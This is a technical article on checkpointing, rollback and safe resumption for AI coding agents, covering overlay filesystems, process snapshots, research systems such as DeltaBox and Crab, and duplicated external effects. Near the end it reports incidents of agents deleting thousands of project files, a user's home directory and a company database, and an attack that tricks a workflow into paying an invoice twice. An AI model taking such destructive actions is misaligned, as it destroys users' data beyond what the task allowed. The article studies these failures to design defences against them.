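Worktrees and file checkpoints cover the project's folder, but an agent also changes other parts of the computer. Installing a package may put files in a system folder. A development server keeps part of its state in memory, and so does a debugger, which pauses a program so that someone can inspect its variables. If the computer crashes an hour into a debugging session, a file checkpoint can bring back the source code but not the paused program. Rolling back to a file checkpoint also leaves the new package installed and the server running, even though the project's old files have returned.

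A snapshot of the whole filesystem covers installed packages, and one that includes the memory of running processes covers servers and debuggers too.

### Copy-on-write and overlay filesystems

Copying gigabytes of packages before every tool call would be too slow. Copy-on-write avoids most of this work. The snapshot and the live files share stored data, and the system copies a piece only when a program is about to change it. A new snapshot takes up almost no space and grows as the live files change.

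Filesystems such as ZFS and Btrfs do this for small blocks of data. An overlay filesystem normally does it for whole files, by stacking one folder on another. The lower layer holds the original files and, according to the Linux kernel documentation, does not need to be writable. The upper layer starts empty and takes all the writes. Programs see a combined folder, in which a file in the upper layer hides the lower file of the same name.

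Suppose the payment project is the lower layer. When the edit tool opens `billing.py` for writing, Linux first copies the file to the upper layer, and the change goes into the copy. The kernel documentation calls this copy-up. The new version of `worker.py` also goes in the upper layer, even though the agent changed it with `sed` instead of the edit tool. If the agent deletes a file, Linux puts a marker in the upper layer to hide the original.

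The harness rolls back by discarding the upper layer. To keep the work, it has to copy the upper layer into the project, and a halt can interrupt that copying like any other change to several files. *Fork, Explore, Commit* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes BranchFS, a filesystem that gives each attempt at a task its own upper layer. When an attempt succeeds, BranchFS applies the deletions, then copies the changed files. If the agent had moved `billing.py` to another folder, a crash between these two steps could leave the project with no copy of it.

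Wang and Zheng describe this commit as atomic, but their evaluation measures its speed and doesn't test a crash. The upper layer still holds complete copies during the commit, so it could serve as a journal for finishing the commit after a crash. BranchFS also makes the original files read-only while attempts are open, which prevents conflicts but keeps the user from editing the project.

Creating a branch took about 0.3 milliseconds, whether the folder held 100 files or 10,000. Committing one megabyte of changes took 2.1 milliseconds.

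### Adding the memory of running programs

The usual tool for saving running processes on Linux is CRIU (Checkpoint/Restore in Userspace). It freezes a group of processes, writes their memory and a record of their open files to disk, and can later rebuild the processes from the saved data.

Saving memory usually takes much longer than saving files. *Crab* (Wu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) measured both on a large cloud server. ZFS snapshots of the files took at most 22 milliseconds. Saving 16 processes of 128 megabytes each at the same time took 1.3 seconds, and saving 64 processes of one gigabyte each took 47 seconds.

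The files and the memory also have to come from the same moment. If a harness restores only the files, a running program may still rely on data that is no longer on disk. If it restores only the memory, the program may resume with files that have changed since the snapshot.

### E2B: saving a whole virtual machine

E2B rents out cloud sandboxes. Each is a small virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. A snapshot saves the machine's whole disk and memory, so nobody has to work out which files and processes to save. According to E2B, taking a snapshot briefly pauses the machine and drops its open connections. To roll back, the developer starts a new machine from the snapshot. Snapshots are not automatic, and E2B suggests taking one before a risky operation such as a database migration.

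E2B can also pause a machine and resume it later. E2B says that pausing takes about four seconds per gigabyte of memory and resuming takes about one second. By default, however, E2B kills a sandbox that reaches its time limit, and E2B's *Sandbox lifetime* warns that the state is then gone. The agent could lose even its finished edits, unless it had pushed them to a server or the developer had taken a snapshot. Developers can have the sandbox pause at the limit instead, which is worth setting up before a long task.

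E2B's *Filesystem-only snapshots* describes a lighter option that saves the filesystem without the memory. The new machine boots from disk, so it has the installed packages but not the programs that were running.

### DeltaBox: saving only what changed

Most of a sandbox stays the same from one step to the next, where a step is one answer from the model and the tool calls it requests. In the code-repair runs that Dong, Du and colleagues analysed in *DeltaBox* (2026), an average step changed about 12% of the process memory and 0.005% of the files. Their sandbox, DeltaBox, therefore saves only the changes. It takes a checkpoint between two actions, while the agent waits for the model:

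1. The agent's process duplicates itself with `fork`, a Linux operation in which the original and the duplicate share memory until one of them writes to it. DeltaBox freezes the duplicate and keeps it as a template.
2. DeltaBox makes the current upper layer read-only and puts an empty one on top.
3. It registers the template and the layers as one checkpoint. If a crash comes before this, the incomplete checkpoint never becomes available for a restore.
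4. In the background, CRIU writes the memory changes to disk as a second copy.

To roll back, DeltaBox ends the current process, switches to the old layers and forks the template. Linux's standard overlay filesystem can't switch layers while programs have files open, so Dong and colleagues modified it.

DeltaBox was tested on tree searches, in which an agent tries a repair, tests it and often returns to an earlier state to try another. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, and an average run had 26 checkpoints and 28 restores. The table gives the mean times in milliseconds.

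| System | What it saves | Checkpoint | Restore |
|---|---|---|---|
| File copy and replay | files, then repeats earlier commands | 313, once per run | 14,221 |
| Firecracker with disk snapshots | virtual machine | 648 | 2,568 |
| CRIU and file copies | files and processes | 568 | 610 |
| CubeSandbox | virtual machine | 840 | 644 |
| E2B, on the researchers' own server | virtual machine | 1,072 | 425 |
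| DeltaBox | files and processes | 11 | 2 |

In longer replays, E2B's checkpoints and restores added 64–86% to the time taken by the model and the agent's actions. DeltaBox added 1–2%, because it did nearly all of its checkpoint work while the agent was waiting anyway.

This speed requires extra memory. Without cleanup, memory use grew to 4.7 times its starting level within 28 checkpoints. DeltaBox can limit this growth by deleting templates and using the slower CRIU copies, which took about 9 milliseconds to restore. It can also skip full checkpoints for commands listed as harmless, such as `grep`, and rerun them after a restore if necessary.

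DeltaBox's file snapshots cover only the task's repository, so a package that the agent installs elsewhere in the virtual machine would survive a rollback. The system also suits deliberate backtracking better than crashes. A machine crash would destroy the templates, so recovery would depend on the copies that CRIU had finished writing. DeltaBox passed all 61 of its filesystem checks, but none involved killing the machine.

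### Crab: choosing which steps to save

Daytona, another sandbox company, gives the example of an agent that searches the code for an outdated function and then upgrades a package. Only the upgrade needs a checkpoint, because the search changes nothing. A harness can't reliably tell such steps apart by their commands, which is also the weakness of Hermes's list.

Crab, the system that Wu and colleagues built, instead observes what each step did to the operating system:

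1. When the agent sends its next request to the model, Crab treats the previous step as finished.
2. A monitor in the Linux kernel has recorded which files changed. Crab also checks for new or ended processes and for changes in the memory of those still running.
3. Crab saves the files, the processes, both or neither. It ignores most effects that have already disappeared, such as a short-lived process.
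4. It saves while the model is working. If the model answers first, Crab holds back the answer until the checkpoint is complete.

Wu and colleagues compared the monitor's results with manual labels for 2,063 steps. The monitor missed no changes, and it wrongly reported a file change in 2.3% of the steps that had none.

The main experiment used 100 tasks that each agent could solve without a crash. It replayed the recorded runs with one crash at a random point and checked whether the final result was still correct. Terminal-Bench consists of command-line tasks, many of which involve running services, while SWE-bench tasks require a fix to existing code.

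| Recovery method | Claude Code on Terminal-Bench | iFlow CLI on Terminal-Bench | SWE-agent on SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| conversation only | 13% | 8% | 9% |
| conversation and files | 28% | 42% | 100% |
| Crab | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| full checkpoint after every step | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| restart from the beginning | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A replayed agent can't notice that a server is missing and restart it, so these figures could exaggerate the harm from an incomplete restore. But a separate trial on 50 Terminal-Bench tasks suggests that using a live agent doesn't solve the problem. With a live agent, recovery from the conversation alone rose from 6% to 28%, but recovery from the conversation and files fell from 48% to 34%. Wu and colleagues explain that agents sometimes noticed missing state and made things worse trying to repair it.

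Crab skipped the checkpoint after 70% to 87% of steps, depending on the agent and benchmark, and runs with a crash took at most 1.9% longer than runs without one. The savings matter mainly when many sandboxes share a server. With 16 Claude Code sandboxes on one server, tasks took no longer with full checkpoints after every step than with Crab. With 96, the sandboxes competed for the disk, and the median task took 476 seconds with full checkpoints, compared with 127 seconds with Crab.

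If a crash interrupts a command and the agent runs outside the sandbox, Crab restores the state from before the command and reruns the command. In the payment example, Crab would rerun the tests with all four changed files in place. The change to `charge()` would still be half-finished, but the agent could continue with `reports.py`.

### When files are enough

The SWE-bench column suggests that ordinary code repair rarely needs saved processes. *AgentRewind* also reports large gains from restoring only the project folder and the conversation. On 82 engineering tasks, its GPT-5.4 agent completed 87.8% when it could return to an earlier state after getting stuck, compared with 62.2% when it could only continue. The gain on Terminal-Bench 2.0 was smaller, from 78.7% to 83.1%. These results concern an agent's own mistakes, not crashes, but a user who stops an agent often wants to undo a mistake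 too.

Restoring saved processes helps most when the problem is in a running program. Wu and colleagues describe an agent that spent about three minutes trying to kill a stuck process occupying a network port. They estimate that a full rollback would have cut the task from 434 seconds to 307.

### How often to take a checkpoint

Frequent checkpoints waste time, while infrequent ones lose more work when a halt comes. John Young published a simple approximation for the best interval in 1974. Let C be the time a checkpoint takes, M the mean time between halts and T the interval between checkpoints. Checkpoints then take up a share of about C/T of the running time. A halt comes on average halfway through an interval and costs T/2 of work, which is a share of T/(2M). The sum of the two shares is smallest when

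T = √(2CM).

If a halt comes every 1,800 seconds on average, the best interval between checkpoints depends on how long each checkpoint takes. At 0.1 seconds, which is Crab's median, the best interval is about 19 seconds, and checkpoints and lost work together would take up about 1% of the time. At 10 seconds, which corresponds to pausing an E2B machine with 2.5 gigabytes of memory, the best interval is about 190 seconds, and the share would rise to 10.5%.

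The formula assumes that a harness can save at any moment, but the natural time to save is between tool calls, because saving during one may capture a half-written file. The median step in the Terminal-Bench runs took 3.34 seconds, so saving every 19 seconds would mean saving after about every sixth step. During a 20-minute test run, the harness would have no break between tool calls in which to save.

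Young's approximation also assumes that work stops during a checkpoint. If the harness saves while the model is working, the delay is often zero, and the best interval shrinks towards a single step. Time is also a poor measure of how much work an interruption would destroy, since an agent can spend five minutes reading files and then change a database in one second. Saving after each step that changes something, as Crab does, therefore makes more sense than saving at fixed time intervals. A simpler option is to save after a set number of steps. An example for Inspect, the UK AISI's software for testing AI models, saves after every three.

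Users often interrupt an agent because it has made a mistake. The latest checkpoint may already contain that mistake, so the harness needs to keep older ones. Other interruptions come with short notice, such as when cloud companies reclaim spare computers they rent out cheaply. In a test with 60 seconds' notice, Crab took a median of 0.71 seconds to save a sandbox and restore it elsewhere, so it didn't need regular checkpoints for these interruptions.

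### The payment example in a snapshot

Suppose a development server was already running when the agent began, and the user restores a checkpoint taken just before the agent's first edit.

| What the user restores | The six files | Currency column in the database | Development server |
|---|---|---|---|
| shadow repository | old | still there | keeps running, perhaps with new code |
| disk snapshot, database inside | old | gone | needs a restart |
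| disk and memory, database inside | old | gone | running with the old code |
| disk and memory, database outside | old | still there | running with the old code |

Restoring a snapshot rolls back the database only if the snapshot includes it. If one virtual machine holds both the project and the database, restoring its snapshot brings back the old code and the old table together. If the database is on the user's computer or a company server and the agent reaches it over the network, the column the agent added stays. DeltaBox could leave the added column in place even if the database is in the same virtual machine, because databases usually keep their data outside the repository.

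Restoring a database's files while the database program is running is dangerous, because the program's memory will no longer match the disk. The harness has to stop the program first or restore its memory as well. A full restore also removes any edits the user made after the snapshot to the files it covers, as some file rollbacks do.

*Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines 12 checkpoint systems for agents and concludes that saving more state doesn't guarantee a safe recovery, partly because restoring a checkpoint doesn't roll back outside services.

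### Why laptops seldom have this protection

Developers who run an agent directly on their own laptop can't restore the whole computer without also rolling back their email and any other work they have done since the snapshot. The agent's commands have to run in a sandbox so that the snapshot covers only the sandbox. The user then has to set up the project's packages, passwords and databases there, which is often more trouble than running the agent in the existing folder.

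CRIU and overlay filesystems are also Linux tools, so on macOS or Windows the sandbox would need a Linux virtual machine. Wang and Zheng point out that even on Linux, mounting an ordinary overlay requires administrator rights, and Btrfs and ZFS snapshots work only on disks that use those filesystems. BranchFS needs no administrator rights, but it doesn't save processes. When they tested it on a computer with a laptop processor and 8 gigabytes of memory, it read files at 19% of the normal speed, or 82% in a faster mode.

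Memory snapshots also take up disk space and may contain passwords that a program had loaded. Wang and Zheng think saving only files is enough for most of today's uses.

*Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) aims to bring fuller snapshots to the user's own machine. The system runs the agent's commands in a container, using ZFS to snapshot files and CRIU to snapshot running processes. On nine system-administration tasks, a snapshot after every tool call added 1% to the running time, compared with 20% for full copies. On 16 software build and configuration tasks, it added less than 3%, compared with 59% for full copies. Planarian can also reverse some changes to a remote database by running compensating operations. Guo and colleagues ran these tests on a server with 24 processor cores and 128 gigabytes of memory, so the delays on a laptop could be longer.

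Columbia DAPLab's *StateFork* (2026) offers harness developers a common interface to several snapshot systems, which could make snapshots easier to add. For now, file checkpoints are probably enough for a laptop user who wants a bug fixed. For a task that changes a database or configures services, it is safer to run the agent in a virtual machine with a copy of the database and take a snapshot of the machine before the agent starts.

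## When files and conversation return to different points

An agent's knowledge of a project is in its conversation, while the project's files are on disk. A rollback can restore one without the other, or restore them to different points in time. The agent then continues from a conversation that doesn't match the files.

The model can't detect this mismatch by itself, because it has only what the harness sends it. *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (2026) describes Ark, a research prototype whose harness adds a summary to every request, listing the files the agent has read, the searches it has made and whether it has run the test suite. If somebody then restores older files, the record of the test run is still true, but it is no longer evidence about the restored code.

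### A test result without its code

Suppose the agent in the payment example resumes and finishes the change to `charge()`. The tests then fail because its `sed` pattern also changed a line in `worker.py` that it shouldn't have. The agent corrects the line, the tests pass, and the harness adds the test result to the conversation. The user dislikes how the agent made the correction, so they restore the files to their state just before it but keep the conversation.

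The files are now from an earlier point than the conversation, so the mistake in `worker.py` is back even though the latest test result in the conversation is a pass. If the user asks for a commit, the agent has no obvious reason to run the tests again.

If the user rewinds the conversation to the original request but leaves the files alone, the agent no longer has a record of its edits. It may find that `charge()` already accepts a currency and assume the user wrote that code, or it may write a second migration for a column the table already has.

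### When a checkpoint is consistent

*Safe to Resume?*, the study of 12 checkpoint systems, gives an exact condition for which combinations make sense. It treats an agent system as a set of components that change separately, such as the conversation, the files and the running tools. A checkpoint saves one state of each component in some set K.

Let H be the set of all events that produced the saved states, and let a ≺ b mean that event a is a cause of event b. The checkpoint is consistent if, for every event b in H, H also contains every cause a ≺ b that belongs to a component in K. The model draws on Chandy and Lamport's 1985 work on snapshots of distributed systems.

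The correction to `worker.py` involves three events, each a cause of the next. The agent decides to make the edit, the file changes, and a passing test result is added to the conversation. The first and third events belong to the conversation, and the second belongs to the files.

| Conversation from | Files from | Events in H | Consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| after the tests | after the edit | 1, 2, 3 | yes |
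| after the tests | before the edit | 1, 3 | no, 2 is missing |
| before the decision | after the edit | 2 | no, 1 is missing |
| just after the decision | before the edit | 1 | yes |
| before the decision | before the edit | none | yes |

The files and the conversation don't have to come from exactly the same moment. In the fourth row, the agent has asked for an edit that the harness has not yet made, which happens briefly in every normal run.

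The condition applies only to components that the checkpoint covers. A checkpoint of the files alone can therefore be consistent and still leave the agent with a misleading conversation, so a checkpoint also has to cover everything that later work depends on.

### Five kinds of failure

Wu and colleagues tested how often restores go wrong. They ran 347 tasks on each of five systems, for 1,735 executions. Of these tasks, 241 came from Terminal-Bench and 106 from AgentBench, which includes operating-system commands, databases and a simulated household. In each execution, they restored one randomly chosen checkpoint and looked for five kinds of failure.

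| Failure | What goes wrong | Example | Share of executions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete coverage | the checkpoint leaves out part of the agent system that later work needs | the files return, but a test server still runs newer code | 67.2% |
| Inconsistent components | the restored parts come from incompatible moments | the conversation has a pass for code that is gone | 28.2% |
| Stale external assumptions | the outside world has changed since the checkpoint | a saved list of employees includes someone who has left | 11.4% |
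| Different behaviour on replay | the agent repeats a step and gets a different result | a test run samples other cases and misses a bug | 67.7% |
| Forgotten external effects | an outside effect remains, but the agent's record of it is gone | the agent creates a second access key and loses track of the first | 2.3% |

AI agents did most of the analysis, and when the researchers checked every case by hand, they agreed with 99.5% of the results.

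For these percentages, the researchers counted any mismatch involving something that could change a task's outcome, whether or not it did, so many of the affected tasks could still have ended well. For replay, they repeated the work after the checkpoint three times and looked for a relevant difference. But language models vary from run to run anyway, and a different route can lead to an equally good program.

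The 2.3% is low mainly because few of the tasks changed anything in an outside service. An agent that sends messages or makes payments would have many more chances to forget an external effect.

### Workflow state, files and whole machines

Two of the five systems, LangGraph and CrewAI, are toolkits for building agents as workflows with defined steps. They save messages, results and the steps still to run, but not the project's files. Hermes and Cline save files, and E2B saves a whole virtual machine. The table gives the share of each system's 347 executions in which a failure appeared.

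| System | Incomplete coverage | Inconsistent components | Stale assumptions | Different replay | Forgotten effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | 86% | 0% | 29% | 66% | 5% |
| CrewAI | 95% | 0% | 0% | 80% | 2% |
| Hermes | 73% | 69% | 13% | 63% | 3% |
| Cline | 82% | 72% | 0% | 79% | 1% |
| E2B | 0% | 0% | 16% | 50% | 0.3% |

LangGraph and CrewAI save all their workflow state at the same point, so its parts are consistent with each other, but they don't save the files. Hermes and Cline include the files, so they have to keep the files and the conversation consistent. Hermes restores the files from whichever checkpoint the user picks but removes only the latest turn from the conversation. A user who goes back four turns still has three turns of discussion about work that is no longer on disk.

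E2B avoids the first two failures because it saves the machine's files and memory together. If the harness runs outside the machine and keeps the conversation there, the files and conversation could still return to different points. A machine snapshot also can't prevent changes outside the machine or make a model produce exactly the same output again.

The systems in the table save at different times, so it is not a ranking of products. CrewAI had no stale assumptions because its checkpoints came at the start of a task, before the agent had learned anything that could go out of date. Restoring such an early checkpoint also discards the most work. For E2B, the researchers took a snapshot after every tool call, which many developers wouldn't do. Interpreting Cline's result also requires knowing that its restore menu lets users return files and conversation to the same point.

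### What users can choose to restore

Claude Code's rewind menu can restore the code, the conversation or both. Cline has the same three choices, called Restore Files, Restore Task Only and Restore Files & Task. IBM's coding agent can restore files with or without the conversation, but not the conversation alone. The Restore button in Kiro's editor rewinds both together.

Users have good reasons to restore files and conversation separately. Cline recommends restoring only the files when the discussion was productive but the code broke something, because the agent can then use that discussion to try another implementation. When the code is good but the conversation has gone off track, the user can keep the files and rewind the conversation. IBM suggests restoring only the files to compare alternative implementations.

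Claude Code's menu can also lead to a mismatch between files and conversation. According to Anthropic, the two options that restore code appear only if the harness has recorded file changes since the selected prompt. If the agent's only change was to `worker.py` with `sed`, which the harness doesn't record, the user can rewind only the conversation. That removes the change from the agent's context but leaves it on disk.

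The rewind function in Anthropic's developer kit restores files but leaves the conversation as it is, so developers who build on Claude Code have to handle the mismatch themselves.

### Restoring both and keeping notes

*AgentRewind* reports gains from restoring the files and the conversation together and adding the agent's own notes on the failed attempt. To see which parts mattered, the researchers removed them one at a time and ran the same 82 tasks.

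| What happens when the agent is stuck | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| files and conversation go back, notes added | 87.8% |
| only the files go back, notes added | 65.9% |
| nothing goes back | 62.2% |
| files and conversation go back, no notes | 51.2% |
| only the conversation goes back, notes added | 43.9% |

Restoring only the files was just three tasks better than carrying on. Restoring only the conversation was much worse, probably because the agent had to work among changes that were no longer in its conversation history. Restoring both without notes was also worse than carrying on, since the agent could repeat the same mistake.

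In one task, an agent repaired a software library and then ran a catalogue generator with the wrong setting, which overwrote six test files the agent was supposed to preserve. The agent rolled back to just before that command, which kept the repairs and recovered the test files. It learned from the notes that the setting was wrong, and it finished the task on the next attempt.

A user can do something similar by hand. When Claude Code restores a conversation, it puts the selected prompt back in the input box, where the user can add a sentence about what went wrong. This will probably often work better than keeping the whole conversation. But the experiment tested agents that were stuck, and a user who only wants to compare two designs may still prefer to keep the discussion.

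### Telling the agent that files have changed

Google's *Rewind*, a guide to the corresponding menu in Gemini CLI, warns that users who revert only the code may need to tell the model that the files have changed. A harness could send this message automatically, but the wording matters.

In *When Agent Context Goes Stale*, Liu, Fang and Qian (2026) tested several kinds of notice. They turned 40 trivia questions into folders of documents and altered a fact in each folder. After an agent read the false version, the test program restored the original, and the agent had to answer from the restored files.

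Three recent models answered between 15 and 24 of the 40 questions correctly when they weren't told that a file had changed. Alerting them to the change raised this to between 23 and 31. Requiring them to look at a diff raised it to between 31 and 38, but used more tokens than any other method.

The alert helped mainly when it led the agent to read the file again. With GLM 5.2, one of the models tested, the agent was right in 17 of 18 cases when it reread the file after an alert, and in only 6 of 22 when it didn't. A notice after a rollback should therefore tell the agent to reread the restored files before it relies on them. It should also list anything the rollback did not restore, such as the currency column in the database.

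Liu and colleagues also built Concord, which corrects the conversation itself. Concord stores a hash of each file the agent reads. When a file changes, Concord updates the old text in the conversation if the difference is small. Otherwise, it removes the text and makes the agent read the file again. With Concord, all three models answered all 40 questions correctly and used 46% fewer tokens overall than with the diff method.

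Trivia questions are simpler than programming, and the agents couldn't run tests that might have exposed the problem. Concord also detects only changes made through one patch tool, so a rollback would have to notify it separately. Concord doesn't correct summaries, plans or decisions based on the old text. If the agent has already concluded that `worker.py` is finished, replacing the file's contents in the conversation leaves that conclusion in place.

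### Tying test results to the files they tested

A harness can also use hashes to check whether files have changed since a test ran. Many harnesses with a shadow repository already calculate a tree hash for each snapshot. The harness would save this hash with each test command and its result, then compare it with the current hash before a commit.

In the example, the tests passed on the version with the corrected `worker.py`. The rollback changes the hash, so the harness marks that result as out of date. If the user undoes the rollback, the hash matches again and the result applies without another test run.

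The files have to be hashed both before and after the tests, because they may change during the run. Even if the hashes match, the tests could give a different result, since the hash doesn't cover ignored files, packages installed elsewhere or the database. Conversely, correcting a spelling mistake in a comment changes the hash and makes a valid result look out of date, but this only leads to an unnecessary test run.

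Wu and colleagues give similar advice about everything an agent records. Across all their executions, they found 1,357 phrases whose meaning depended on when the agent used them, including 222 uses of "now" and 178 of "current state". A record that tests pass on the current code becomes false after a rollback, but it stays true if it names the version of the code that was tested.

The simplest remedy is to rerun the tests after every rollback, which is sensible when they take a few seconds. If they take 20 minutes, the harness can use the hash to decide whether to rerun them. If the restored version is half-finished, a harness that saved earlier test results for it can separate expected failures from new ones.

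### What a correct resume must guarantee

Even when the files and conversation match, a harness can resume incorrectly by repeating or skipping work. Khan (2026), in *Resume Means Resume*, sets out six requirements for systems that save and resume workflows:

- Work continues from the last saved state, or from an identical state rebuilt from the saved log.
- A completed step does not produce its outside effect a second time.
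- If a user returns to a saved question and deliberately starts a new branch with a different answer, the new answer counts.
- The system refuses to save malformed data.
- One approval can be used only once, even if it arrives twice.
- Identical saved logs always lead to the same decision about which steps to skip and which to repeat.

Khan tested five toolkits, including LangGraph and CrewAI, with short scripted programs instead of language models, and no two behaved alike. LangGraph skipped completed steps after a pause for approval but repeated them after a crash. Another toolkit, pydantic-graph, couldn't restore its saved file after a crash in the middle of a step, so it neither repeated steps nor made progress.

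LangGraph also failed the third requirement. When a test program approved a step, returned to the same checkpoint and then refused the step, LangGraph ignored the refusal and reused the earlier approval. The fault appeared in all 80 runs with real Claude models.

CrewAI's fault was harder to see. According to its documentation, a restored workflow continues "without re-running completed work". In Khan's test, the first step finished, the second crashed, and CrewAI ran the first step again after the restore. It had also rebuilt its data from the starting values, so the final total was correct. Only a log kept outside CrewAI showed that the first step had taken effect twice. If that step had charged a customer's card, the customer would have paid twice while the workflow's data looked right.

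A resume can also be technically correct but come too late. *DART* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that proposes meeting times from several people's calendars, sends invitations, and later discovers that its calendar data was out of date. The harness can restore and repeat the first step, but the invitations may now be for a time that the new results rule out.

DART therefore tests a possible restore point before using it. DART must be able to identify which piece of work failed, and that piece must have reached a complete handoff, with everything the next step needs. Restoring it must not reopen unrelated work, and the rules for its outside effects must allow a rollback. DART also refuses a restore if later, committed work has already used the result. In 47 test recoveries, it allowed 35, none of them unsafe, and justifiably blocked the other 12.

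These tests require people to define the steps and their rules in advance, but a coding agent chooses its own steps. A harness could approximate the last check by recording which files each step read and changed. If the agent read the new `billing.py` before editing `worker.py`, the harness could warn against restoring `billing.py` alone. This record would be incomplete, because shell commands can read files without the harness detecting it.

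When DART finds no acceptable restore point, it runs the whole task again. Yang and colleagues call this safe but wasteful, but in the calendar example the first invitations would still be in people's inboxes.

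## Changes that file rollback cannot reach

An external effect is a change outside the recovery boundary, such as an invitation that has reached someone's inbox. Coding agents cause external effects when they alter a database, push commits or publish a package. Restoring the project's files does not reverse any of these changes, and some cannot be fully reversed.

### Where external effects end up

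| External effect | What can offset it | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| changed files outside the project | a backup | the loss of anything newer than the backup |
| database change | a reverse migration or a backup | lost or altered records |
| pushed commits | a new commit that reverses them | copies that other people have fetched |
| pull request (a request to review and merge a branch) | closing it | notifications and comments |
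| published package | withdrawing it or releasing a fixed version | copies that users have installed |
| new cloud server | deleting it | charges for the time it ran |
| message | a correction | the original in the recipient's inbox |

File rollback may not cover every file in a project. In September 2026, a developer wrote on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files in 103 seconds. TechRadar's *Do not let programs run commands on your machine* notes that the post has disappeared, so the details depend on one person's account.

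The agent was repairing software for analysing stock-options data, and had to rebuild a test environment as part of the work. According to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*, the agent mistook junctions, which are pointers to folders elsewhere on the disk, for ordinary folders and followed them into the live files. A French report, *Un agent IA Claude Code aurait supprimé en seulement 103 secondes*, attributes the deletion to a cleanup script the agent had written.

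A checkpoint of the test environment alone would probably not have contained the live files. The deletion also damaged the project's Git repository so badly that the developer could not recover the file history. Checkpoints stored in that repository would also have been at risk, but a copy on another computer would have survived.

An agent can also delete files unrelated to the project. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev's entire profile directory during routine backup* describes an agent that mistook a user's home directory for a temporary backup and deleted it to undo an error. Such a deletion can also remove Claude Code's conversation log.

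Databases are usually further out of file rollback's reach. In April 2026, a coding agent deleted a database belonging to the company PocketOS, and rolling back the project files could not have restored it.

An agent that halts just after running a command like those in the junction and PocketOS incidents leaves the same damage, possibly without a final message to explain it. A halt did not cause either of those incidents.

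### The gap between an action and its record

Suppose the agent in the payment example resumes, finishes all six files and pushes them on a branch called `currency`. It then asks GitHub to open a pull request. GitHub creates the pull request and sends back its number, which the harness saves in the conversation log.

GitHub creates a pull request on its servers, and the harness records it in a log on another computer. If the harness stops between these two steps, the pull request exists but isn't in the log, so the agent may try to open another when it resumes. A network timeout can cause the same uncertainty while the harness is still running, because GitHub may have created the pull request even though the harness received no response.

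If the harness instead records the pull request as open before sending the request, a halt between the two steps leaves a log entry for a pull request that doesn't exist. The agent may then tell the user that the work is ready for review.

In *Safe to Resume?*, Wu and colleagues also tested both orders of action and record on 96 small workflows. They forced a failure between the two steps, then resumed from the latest checkpoint. A workflow failed the test if it repeated an action or skipped one that had not happened.

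| Action | Workflows | Failures when acting first | Failures when recording first |
|---|---|---|---|
| payment | 30 | 28 | 29 |
| message | 31 | 29 | 30 |
| resource change | 35 | 33 | 34 |
| total | 96 | 90 | 93 |

Either order can therefore cause an error. An interrupted agent can repeat an action if it acts before recording it, or skip the action if it records first. Skipping is usually better for a payment, because someone can still send the money later. Repeating is better for cancelling a stolen password, because cancelling it twice is harmless but leaving it active is dangerous.

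The experiment doesn't show how often this happens, because every failure occurred exactly in the gap. A request to GitHub normally takes about a second, so a random halt will seldom interrupt it, but a migration on a large table can run for an hour, which makes an interruption more likely.

An attacker can also cause the failure on purpose. In one of Wu and colleagues' attacks, a LangGraph workflow paid an invoice and then requested a receipt from a server the attacker controlled. The server returned an error, so LangGraph never recorded the payment. It resumed from the earlier checkpoint and paid again, although the user had approved only one payment. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that all 10 runs with a restored checkpoint duplicated an action, compared with none of the 10 runs without one.

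### When one system can do both steps

A single transaction can close this gap if the action and its record are in the same database. Migration tools usually list the migrations they have applied in a table in the database they are changing. The database program PostgreSQL can add the currency column and update that table in one transaction, so after a crash the database has both changes or neither. MySQL, another database program, commits most structural changes immediately, so an interruption can still leave one change without the other.

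A file rollback doesn't remove entries from the database table that lists applied migrations. Suppose an agent applies `0007.sql`, the user restores the old files, and the agent then writes a different `0007.sql`. A migration tool that recognises migrations only by name would skip the new file, because the table already lists `0007`.

GitHub and email servers can't take part in a transaction with the harness's log. For effects on these systems, the harness needs a way to handle an uncertain outcome or to avoid producing the effect too early.

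| Remedy | For the migration | For the pull request |
|---|---|---|
| stable idempotency key | the migration's name, listed in the database | the branch and its target |
| record of intent | "about to apply `0007`" | "about to open a pull request from `currency`" |
| check before retrying | look for a complete column | look for a pull request from that branch |
| delay | test on a disposable copy of the database | open it after the user accepts the change |
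| compensation | remove the column | close the pull request |

### Keys that stay the same

An idempotency key is a unique label that the caller attaches to a request. If the server receives the same key twice, it returns the first result without acting again. Many payment services accept these keys, which make a retry safe even when it is unclear whether the first attempt succeeded.

The retry has to use the same key as the first attempt, but it may not if the model makes up the key. In one scenario from Zheng and colleagues, an agent transfers 500 dollars, crashes and returns to a checkpoint from before the transfer. It then generates a new reference number, so the bank treats the second transfer as a separate payment. Setting the model to give its most predictable output doesn't reliably prevent this, because small rounding differences in the hardware can still change the text.

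The harness should therefore create the key and store it somewhere a rollback doesn't change. For a pull request, the branch name partly serves as a key, because GitHub doesn't allow two open pull requests from the same branch to the same target. But if the agent loses its record of the first branch and pushes the work again to a new branch, `add-currency`, GitHub will accept a second pull request.

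Zheng and colleagues propose catching such differences by logging every irreversible tool call. After a restore, a small language model would compare each new call with the log. If only incidental details differ, such as a reference number, the harness would return the saved result. If the recipient or the amount differs, the harness would block the call until someone explicitly chose to start a new line of work. They have not built this system, and they acknowledge that the model could make mistakes or be deliberately tricked.

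### A record of intent

In the experiment, recording the action before taking it failed because the record treated the action as complete. A record of intent leaves the outcome open. Before the harness sends the request, it writes to disk that it is about to open a pull request from `currency`, along with the key. It adds the result when the response arrives.

After a halt, an entry with a result means the action happened, an entry without a result means the outcome is unknown, and no entry means the harness never sent the request. As with the journal for file edits, the harness has to flush each entry before it sends the request.

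Shell commands make external changes harder to record. If the agent runs a script that applies a migration, pushes a branch and sends a message, the harness can record only that the script started. It would be better for the agent to make each external change in a separate tool call.

### Checking before trying again

When an entry's outcome is unknown, the harness can use the entry to check whether the change was made. It can search GitHub for pull requests from the `currency` branch, or check whether the currency column exists in the database. If the change is already there, the harness adds the missing result to its record and continues.

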